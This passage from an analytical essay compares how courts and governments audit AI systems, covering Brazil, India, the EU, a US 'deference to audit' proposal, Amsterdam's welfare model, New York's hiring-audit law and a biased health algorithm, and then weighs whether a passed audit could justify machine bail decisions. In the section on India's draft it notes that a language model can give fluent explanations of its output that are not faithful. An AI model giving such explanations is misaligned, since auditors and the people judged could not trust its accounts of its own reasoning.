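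The audits don't require unrestricted access to source code, provided the court has other ways to oversee how the system uses data and makes decisions. A court can also leave the code out of Sinapses, the national platform for judicial AI, if a licence limits public sharing, but it must then list the models, their versions and their suppliers. Courts may not use private or external language models for high-risk purposes. With language models, that rule may matter more than the ones on source code, because it makes auditors less likely to encounter a company's trade secrets in high-risk uses.

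If an audit finds discriminatory bias, the court must take corrective measures, which can include suspending the system. If nobody can remove the bias, the court must stop using the system, cancel its registration and write a report explaining why. Few rules specify the consequences of a failed audit so clearly, but the resolution doesn't define how much bias is too much. The COMPAS dispute showed how much the answer depends on how bias is measured.

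The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders may also see audit reports and the system's settings. If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the bar, prosecutors and other authorised bodies may see its impact assessment and ask a national committee to consider an audit, though the committee can refuse. Neither right was in the draft approved in committee in December (CNJ, 2024); they were added before adoption. The lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society representatives on the national committee may speak but not vote, a restriction that was also missing from the draft.

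High-risk systems need regular audits, while low-risk ones need only periodic monitoring and review, although the committee is supposed to arrange audits for every system "whenever possible". Applying the law to specific facts and reaching a conclusion is high-risk. Producing text that helps a judge write a decision is low-risk if she supervises it and finalises the document herself. A language model that drafts a complete ruling arguably does both. The court that builds or buys the tool classifies it first and has an obvious incentive to call it low-risk, though the committee can overrule the court.

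Disclosure rules make an audit like the one in Catalonia harder. When a judge uses generative AI to help write a decision, the court's internal system must record it, but the judge can choose whether to mention it in the decision. So a university researcher with 10,000 published rulings couldn't reliably tell which ones a model had helped write.

### India's in-house audits

India's proposal also covers legal and ethical questions, but its audits are internal to the courts. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) calls for continuous monitoring and periodic technical, legal and ethical audits, whose findings determine whether a system stays in use. According to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026), the audits must take place at least once a year.

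The proposal was published for comment on 3 June 2026. Chief Justice Surya Kant still described it as a draft in a speech on 1 October, reported in ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). If it is adopted, the chief justice of each High Court would choose the starting date for the courts under it, and could choose different dates for different provisions. A High Court could therefore allow new tools in January and start the audits much later.

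| | Brazil | India (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Matters audited | Rights, bias, legal and ethical compliance, security, performance | Technical, legal and ethical matters |
| Frequency | Regularly for high-risk systems, at intervals the national committee can set | At least once a year |
| Auditors | Courts, with outside audits possible | In-house only |
| Source code | Unrestricted access not required | Closed to outside auditors |
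| Access to results | Audit reports for the bar, prosecutors and public defenders; public conclusions of impact assessments | Outcomes in a public annual report |
| Predicting crimes or reoffending | Barred as a basis for judicial decisions | Barred |
| Predicting missed court dates | Not named in the ban | Barred |

The last two rows matter most for Ames. India's draft prohibits risk scoring, which it defines to include estimating whether someone will fail to appear in court. Brazil's ban covers predictions of crime and reoffending, so a tool that predicted only missed hearings might fall outside it, although other provisions could still restrict the tool. India's draft and Brazil's ban both exclude some systems from court, however well they perform in an audit.

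Keeping audits in-house makes sense because court files contain the names of victims and witnesses, and each additional person who handles the files could leak them. DSCI notes that contracts must give the court's own auditors full audit and inspection rights, so they don't have to rely on a vendor's cooperation. An Indian court's auditor would therefore have much better access to the system than Loomis had.

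The audits would not be fully independent, because the AI Secretariat in each High Court would manage operations and implementation as well as audits. It could also fast-track the approval of low-risk administrative tools, so its auditors might be reviewing a tool that their own colleagues had approved. Publishing the outcomes each year would remove the secrecy that usually surrounds internal audits, but nobody outside could check those outcomes against the data in the way Barenstein did with ProPublica's.

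The legal publisher Chambers reads the regulation as requiring all audits to be in-house, and DSCI says that code and data must not go to any external party. But the clause, as Chambers quotes it, forbids courts to share code and datasets with third parties "for an audit outside the Court premises". Read literally, that might let a university researcher examine the system at the courthouse. The final text could allow supervised inspection on the premises, which would protect the code and data and still give the court a second opinion.

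The draft's definition of explainability is another weak point. It counts a system as explainable if, on request, the system can give someone without technical knowledge a comprehensible account of how it reached its output. A language model can produce such an account for almost any recommendation, whether or not the account is faithful. An auditor who confirmed only that the explanations were clear could therefore miss that they were false. The draft also restricts "black box" systems, whose internal logic users can't understand, but the effect on language models would depend on whether courts treated a fluent one as a black box.

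Forbes India's *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first* defends the draft's audits, registers and incident reports as "trust infrastructure". It argues that people accept decisions they see as fair even when they lose, so courts need legitimacy before they can use AI more widely. This is a good argument for audits in general but a weaker one for the draft's audits, because a litigant who already distrusts the court has little reason to trust its examination of its own software.

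### European rules and international guidance

The European Union's AI Act makes a system's developer responsible for most of the checking. It classifies AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, aren't included. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. It bans using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

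The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks to fundamental rights, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and test for accuracy. The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it, though the trial in Dane County and the Cigna case suggest that oversight can work very differently in different places. An outside body must assess whether developers of some biometric systems have met the requirements, while developers of judicial systems assess this themselves.

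As a public body, the court must itself assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, including who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and what the court will do if that harm occurs. This assessment is about values, but a court could complete it without running any test files. In Ames's case, the court might write that homeless defendants face a higher risk of unjustified detention and that a judge will review each recommendation. This would identify the right danger but not measure how often it occurs.

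Public authorities can demand more access than outside auditors can. Under the EU AI Act, they can demand documents and training data, and can obtain source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have been insufficient. The Act assigns supervision of AI used in courts to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, and forbids them to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. An authority could probably test whether a bail system discriminates, but it would have to be careful about telling a judge how she should have weighed the system's advice.

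These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European court can install a high-risk system without the rights assessment, and the system's supplier doesn't have to complete the self-assessment. The ban on predicting crime from profiles already applies.

International guidance is broader but not binding. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals include human rights and auditability among their principles, so a court that follows them should at least avoid buying a system nobody can examine. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) called for external audits in its 2018 ethical charter, but India's draft departs from the charter on this point. CEPEJ added guidelines on generative AI in courts in 2025.

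The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI to its judges in 2023 and has revised it several times. The guidance mainly covers how individual judges should use AI. They should protect confidential information, check that the output is accurate, look out for bias and take personal responsibility for anything issued in their name. A judge who follows it may catch a false citation, but the guidance does not replace an audit of the AI system.

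An official label such as "compliant" or "approved" can mean different things. In Brazil, it could mean that someone has examined a working system for bias and compatibility with rights. Under the AI Act, it could mean that the developer completed its own checks, and in New York's courts it means that the product is technologically safe. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an independent audit, but only of a narrow set of bias measures. A defendant's lawyer who hears that a system has been approved should ask which meaning the court intends.

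### Should judges defer to an audited agency?

The rules so far require audits, but *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes rewarding US government agencies for them instead. By April 2026, these agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". When someone challenges an agency's decision in court, judges often lack the expertise to evaluate the technical work behind it, and the agency's explanation of an AI's decision may be plausible without being accurate. Under what Caputo calls deference to audit, judges would ask whether the agency had its system properly audited.

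To earn deference, an agency would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier". It would describe what the system does, whether a person reviews its outputs, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how it fails under deliberate attack, and how the agency monitors it. The dossier would also record every change to the system and what information a vendor refuses to disclose. If independent auditors verified that the agency had met the required standards, a court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable.

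A challenger could overturn the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. If a vendor claimed trade secrecy, the court could order confidential disclosure to the challenger's experts. If an update significantly changed the system's outcomes or reasoning, the agency would have to revise the dossier and give public notice.

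Deference to audit could have improved the handling of *Loomis*. State officials had put COMPAS scores in a sentencing report although nobody had finished validating the tool on Wisconsin's population, and the court responded by warning judges about that. Under deference to audit, the missing validation would have been a reason to withhold the presumption, so the state would have had to finish the validation or defend the scores without it. The state would also have had to tell the court what Northpointe was withholding and why.

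The proposal handles the dispute over ProPublica's findings less well. Suppose an agency audits a similar score for predictive parity and the score passes. A challenger then shows that its false positive rate for black defendants is nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The disparity is real, but the agency can reply that it met the standard it was given. Caputo would require agencies to explain choices such as which measure to use and which errors to tolerate, because political decisions made through AI can otherwise look technical. A court should therefore presume that the agency measured predictive parity correctly, but not that it chose the right measure. Agencies will have an incentive to call as many of their choices technical as they can.

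The presumption could also cover more than the audit tested. A random sample in which auditors find no problems may include very few people from a small group, such as homeless claimants. If a court presumed from that result that the system was reasonable for everyone, homeless claimants would have to disprove something the audit had barely tested. One remedy would be to limit the presumption to the groups and kinds of cases that the auditors examined in sufficient numbers.

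A judge can see that a dossier is complete but not whether it is accurate, so the court has to rely on the auditors for that. Caputo acknowledges that an agency's own auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the people they audit. He would add government auditors from outside the agency and a central office for the most important systems. These bodies would need more money and technical staff. If they lacked those resources, agencies could receive a legal benefit for paperwork that no capable outsider had checked.

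Caputo's case for the proposal also depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems. He expects this because auditors can reuse the same tests across many decisions. He accepts that if he is wrong, the dossier will add another layer of procedure to a government that already has too much. Reusing tests is promising for a benefits agency that uses one system for a million similar claims. But a court that uses a language model for bail one day and contract disputes the next would need new test files and a new list of relevant facts for each.

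The bail system raises a further difficulty because the court runs it. When an agency denies someone a benefit, the judge who decides whether to trust the audit works for a different institution. But if Ames appealed against his detention, a higher court would decide whether to defer to an audit commissioned by its own judiciary. With in-house audits like those in India's draft, judges would be deferring to their colleagues. For a court's own AI, the presumption should depend on an audit by someone outside the judiciary, and Ames's lawyer should be able to see the full report and submit her own test files.

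## What audits changed in welfare, hiring and health care

The sixth premise also requires someone to act on what auditors find. Most of the rules on auditing AI in courts are too recent to show whether anyone will, but audits in welfare, hiring and health care have a longer record.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first check, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. Officials expected it to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create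 Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article reprints an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and how many addresses the city had on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. People could trace each score to those facts. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. But they trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so if investigators had wrongly found fault with one group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same.

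The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, officials chose a measure called the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in that group. (ProPublica's false positive rate for COMPAS divides by only the people who did nothing wrong.)

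By this measure, the first model was biased against migrants. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. If the city had instead measured the share of flags that were wrong, Dutch applicants would have seemed worse off, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict between measures.

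The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had made serious errors, compared with 40 of 100 Western applicants. A developer could count each of the 60 non-Western cases with serious errors as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases, so that each set adds up to 50. Reversing the weights for Western applicants also gives 50 and 50. Nationality then no longer predicts errors in the reweighted data, so the model is less likely to penalise traits associated with being foreign.

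Amsterdam's reweighting worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than others, and that reweighting widened this gap, which the city hadn't looked for.

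### The objections and the live pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people on welfare, objected to it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Its comments led the designers to use fewer variables and to drop age, but after six months it stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

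That objection would have applied to a fairer model too. The city's auditors were checking whether the burden of wrong suspicion fell evenly, while the council doubted that the city should impose it this way at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also had doubts about the correction. He warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

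From June to August 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, reversing the first model's pattern. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors.

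The model probably flagged too many applicants because its cut-off suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved investigation. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, so the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because the 1,600 applications produced far fewer wrong flags to compare. Published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers checked the same applications in parallel. MIT Technology Review's article describes such a check, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, leaving the city unable to compare the two directly.

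In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Some team members wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

The audit clearly had an effect, because somebody with the power to stop the system did so within months of the pilot. It is less certain whether applicants are better off. The city went back to caseworkers, whose bias its tests had revealed, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Still, it had little reason to keep a model that caused more investigations without finding errors more reliably. If the city had relied on the tests before the pilot, it would have put the model into full use, because the model had passed on the measure the city cared about most.

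The public knows these details because the city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents as soon as the journalists asked. Elsewhere, they had fought for more than a year to get similar material. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual files, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to run the tests properly, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, a court could use the same arrangement to let a university test its bail system without handing over defendants' names.

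### New York's law on hiring tools

Unlike Amsterdam, whose officials audited a system they controlled, New York City tried to get thousands of private employers to have theirs audited. The city's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

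The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, or 40% of men and 30% of women. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, which gives men a ratio of 1 and women a ratio of 0.75. She does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US federal agencies use, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the 0.75 ratio and keep using the tool.

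If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of women's share to men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

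Auditors may also have little information about the tools they audit. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can directly examine how the tool works or what data it learned from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

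### How employers stayed out of scope

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

Those figures don't prove that the other 253 broke the law, because the law largely lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same software. One weights the software's score at 40% and an interview and a work sample at 30% each, so it must publish an audit. The other weights the score at 30% and the interview and work sample at 35% each, so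 it doesn't have to publish anything unless it uses the score to overrule them. Candidates can't see the weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging the employer's view of them.

When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The city's original proposal would have covered most AI hiring tools, but the final version covered fewer, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The researchers call the result null compliance, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because the employer may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have an audit that it has chosen not to publish.

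Some evidence supports the last possibility. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. A lawyer might well advise withholding an audit, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

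*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024 and found worse results, with 53% containing at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

In 83% of the audits, the auditor also didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes those applicants outnumbered the rest. This missing information can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected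 them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for every audit that gave the necessary numbers. At the bottom of the range, 70% of the impact ratios were below 0.8. This worst case is unlikely because it assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure dropped to 28%. Auditors at Eticas, which audited Catalonia's prison risk tool, have run into the same difficulty. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who both work there, list the reliability of the data among the problems with the law.

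### Who checked the checkers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. DCWP testified that it hadn't received a significant number. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because a rejected candidate usually can't tell whether a tool scored her or whether the law covers that tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. His staff called the city's 311 helpline with test questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

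DCWP had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff repeated the check and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. DCWP had an agreement to get expert help from the city's technology office but had rarely used it.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. (Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.) But DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about,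 or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

Enforcement may become stricter. By November 2026 DCWP had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In October DCWP and two other city agencies declared that companies can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, in a statement quoted in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). More staff would help DCWP find bad or missing audits, but it still couldn't make an employer publish an audit if the employer gives its tool slightly too little weight for the law to apply.

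### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

New York's auditors don't have to ask what a tool is meant to predict when they compare selection rates. In health care, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues asked that question and found one of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias. They published the audit in 2019 as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

The algorithm helped US hospitals and insurers choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. At the large teaching hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients.

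The developer used the predicted cost of a patient's future care as the measure of need. Sick people usually cost more, and insurers keep good records of costs, but costs also depend on how much treatment a patient gets. Black patients had less access to care and, for understandable historical reasons, often less trust in it. They cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them as healthier.

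Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic identification, they had 26% more chronic illnesses. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference, because black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs.

Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above that score. To estimate what their share should have been, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the healthiest white patients above the score with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at that score. The share rose to 46.5%. The simulation relied on recorded illnesses that wouldn't be available to a model predicting the next year's health. When the researchers trained their own models, black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in the one that predicted costs and 26.7% in the one that predicted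 chronic illnesses. The researchers and the developer only had to change what the model predicted, without changing the patients' data or adding race to the model.

The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and when the researchers and developer tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, this difference fell by 84%. The experiment doesn't show how many hospitals later received a corrected version.

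After the results became public, New York State officials wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, in October 2019. They asked the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm didn't discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health care providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in tools that support decisions about patients.

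A bail system can have the same flaw. If its developer records every missed hearing as an attempt to escape, the system will learn to treat the hearing Ames missed while in hospital the same way. An auditor who compares the system's predictions with next year's missed hearings will find them accurate.

### Who had the power to act

| | Amsterdam welfare | New York hiring | US care management |
|---|---|---|---|
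| Auditor | City staff, then journalists | Firms paid by employers or vendors | Academic researchers |
| Access | The model and the results of reinvestigated cases | Whatever the employer or vendor supplied | Scores, bills and medical records |
| Value tested | Equal burden of needless investigations | Similar selection rates by race and sex | Equal help for equally sick patients |
| Who could act | The city official in charge | DCWP on missing audits, other authorities on discrimination | The developer, its customers and regulators |
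| Outcome | City stopped the pilot | Few published audits, little enforcement | Developer tested a correction |

The auditors' findings depended heavily on the data they could access. Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records as well as bills to see that the same score meant different things for black and white patients. A New York auditor with only a table of selection rates couldn't make a similar discovery about a hiring tool, because the table doesn't show who would have done the job well.

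The authority to act on the results mattered at least as much. Amsterdam's team knew from the start that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, and the official who received the results controlled the system. In New York, DCWP can fine an employer for having no audit but not for a bad ratio. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can pursue discrimination but wouldn't normally see the audit unless it was already investigating a complaint.

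Newer state laws have moved away from mandatory audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices but lets evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination claims, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois does not require anyone to measure whether AI discriminates, while New York City's law requires that measurement but attaches no consequence to the result. Brazil's rules for courts require measurement and also require a court to stop using a system if nobody can remove its bias.

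### Audits as unearned approval

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none because it gives a system undeserved approval, a practice sometimes called audit washing. The New York audits include several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version didn't appear to report how many people from each group had applied. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had announced a failure. Other audits gave invented applicants random scores, which would be about equal for men and women regardless of how the tool treated real people.

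Even a careful audit can lead to premature approval. Before the Smart Check pilot ended, Amsterdam told the public in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. The city's tests supported that statement at the time, but the pilot then revealed new biases.

Even these audits produced public evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. Before Local Law 144, an outsider had almost no way to learn how a commercial hiring tool treated black and white applicants. Now anyone can download the results of 116 audits, because Gerchick and colleagues have published them as a dataset. The audits that employers published also made it possible to catch DCWP's mistakes. The 32 companies in DCWP's review came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled while searching for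 published audits, and the Comptroller's staff then used the same companies to show how little DCWP had noticed.

That is a good reason to keep publishing the numbers, but it doesn't justify the word "passed". The evidence is also skewed, since employers with bad results have the strongest motive to hide them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place and keep old versions available. It would also help if auditors sent their results directly to the agency, so that clients couldn't withhold results they disliked. For a bail system, the court could publish the detention and error rates for each group and the number of defendants whose group the auditor didn't know. It could also name the official who has to suspend the system if a rate crosses a limit set in advance.

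## Whether a passed audit would justify letting a machine decide

Real audits fall short of the argument's premises in many ways, but better tests and stronger laws could fix some of these faults. Suppose they fixed them all. Auditors have a precise standard, the bail system passes every test against it, the reasons it gives are the ones behind its decisions, and it handles real defendants the same way it handled the test cases. It also makes fewer mistakes than the county's judges. The court now proposes to let the system order detention or release by itself, with a judge stepping in only on appeal.

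Letting a machine decide goes further than the argument for auditing, which assumed that a judge would still review each case. To remove the judge, the court has to show that Ames loses nothing he has a right to when a more accurate machine decides whether he goes to jail.

### The case for letting it decide

Suppose judges get 1,000 of the county's 10,000 bail decisions wrong each year, and the system would get 600 wrong. Keeping the judges then means 400 extra mistakes a year. Some of these mistakes jail people who would have come to court, and others release people who go on to hurt someone. Anyone who defends a right to a human judge has to explain why the victims of these mistakes should suffer for that right.

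In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that courts should evaluate an AI judge by its results, not by how it reaches them. He proposed a contest in which a program and perhaps ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing whose it is. He would accept a program that did at least as well as the average person. On questions of law, the panel would grade each written opinion on how persuasive it was. Volokh would start with AI that drafts opinions for judges. If judges consistently found its drafts persuasive enough to adopt, he would let it make the decision.

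Persuasiveness is a weak test by itself. Suttle and Lillis found that AI judges tended to rule for whichever advocate argued better, and human experts may have the same weakness. Whether Ames will come to court is also largely a question of fact, and Volokh would test findings of fact differently. The law professor Lyria Bennett Moses wants courts to consider an AI judge's processes as well as its outputs and outcomes, according to UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026). The imagined bail system can partly satisfy her, because auditors have confirmed that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

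Winter also compares AI with human judges on equality, transparency and independence. He thinks AI can already do better on equality. In simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues' bail algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities, and Winter suggests that society may even have a duty to adopt AI that improves on human judges. On transparency, he accepts that opaque systems pose severe risks. But policymakers can also use an algorithm to see the options they are choosing between, such as fewer people in jail or less crime, which they can't do when a hundred judges each follow their own unstated policy.

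Winter thinks the greater long-term danger is to judicial independence, and he is unsure how to protect it. A government that wants more people in jail has to influence judges one at a time, and some of them will resist. If one system decides every case, an official could get the same result by lowering the system's cut-off for jailing someone. If that official also controlled the audit standard, the system would still pass its next audit.

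### Someone who can answer for the decision

One objection to the machine is that only a person can answer to Ames for jailing him. It has four steps:

1. Whoever jails a person owes him an account of why, and must face consequences if the account is a bad one.
2. Only someone who can understand criticism and has something at stake can do this.
3. An AI system has taken no oath and loses nothing when it is wrong.
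4. Nobody else can give the account in its place, because nobody else considered the case.

If all four are true, Ames has a complaint even when the system is right about him. A better audit can't remove his complaint, because an audit report describes the system's record and not who decided to jail him.

Defenders of the machine will mostly dispute the last step. They can argue that the chief judge who installed the system could answer for it, much as the head of a hospital answers for its equipment. She could explain to Ames how the system treats missed hearings and show him its record. She could also arrange compensation if it was wrong about him, and resign if it was wrong about hundreds of others.

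Whether that is enough depends on what Ames is entitled to. If he is entitled to an explanation and a remedy, the chief judge can provide both. But he may also be entitled to have the person who jails him think about him first. The chief judge can't provide that, because she approved a system for 10,000 people and never read his file. Few people would ask for this over a parking fine, but it is more reasonable to ask it of a court that is about to lock someone up. The objection may therefore rule out machine judges for some decisions but not others.

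### Whether judging takes more than the right result

Some legal scholars object that the system wouldn't be judging at all. They divide judging into establishing the facts, applying the law to them and justifying the result. To establish facts, a judge has to question people and notice how they answer. To apply the law, she has to understand a rule's purpose and the society it operates in. Her justification should express the reasoning that led to her decision, not just read well. They argue that AI only produces text that resembles the work of someone with these abilities. They consider this a difference in kind, so they don't think further improvement will remove it.

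The objection that a machine lacks understanding is harder to defend when the system has passed every audit. A system that doesn't understand why a hospital stay excuses a missed hearing should make errors on less familiar excuses, such as testifying in another county that day, and a good enough audit would find those errors. If there are none, the objector has to explain why the missing understanding matters to the defendant.

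One possible answer uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving in accordance with it. A driver who stops at a red light because she knows what it means is following a rule. If her engine stalled at every red light, her car would behave in accordance with the rule, but nobody would say that she was following it. On this view, a court is a place where people apply rules they understand, and a machine would be something else even if its results were perfect. The objection doesn't depend on the worry that the engine would eventually stall in the wrong place, since the thought experiment assumes that the system is reliable.

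That view also sets a high standard for human judges. If a decision counts as judging only when the stated reasons produced it, some of the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment weren't judging either. The imagined bail system meets that part of the definition.

The objection is strongest when it concerns how the system gets its facts. The bail system reads a file, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. A judge with Ames in front of her can ask why he missed the hearing and learn about the hospital. A court could let the system ask questions too, but then the auditors would have to test whole conversations, including those with frightened or drunk defendants.

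### Whether Ames could still argue back

A defendant may also object that he can't properly challenge a machine. On this view, a court may jail someone only if he can dispute the decision before somebody with the power to change it. Ames could accept every fact in his file and still argue that a court shouldn't count homelessness against anyone. If he faces only the machine, he can correct errors in his file but can't contest the standard, because the system has no authority to depart from it. If it did so because Ames had made a good point, it would fail its next audit.

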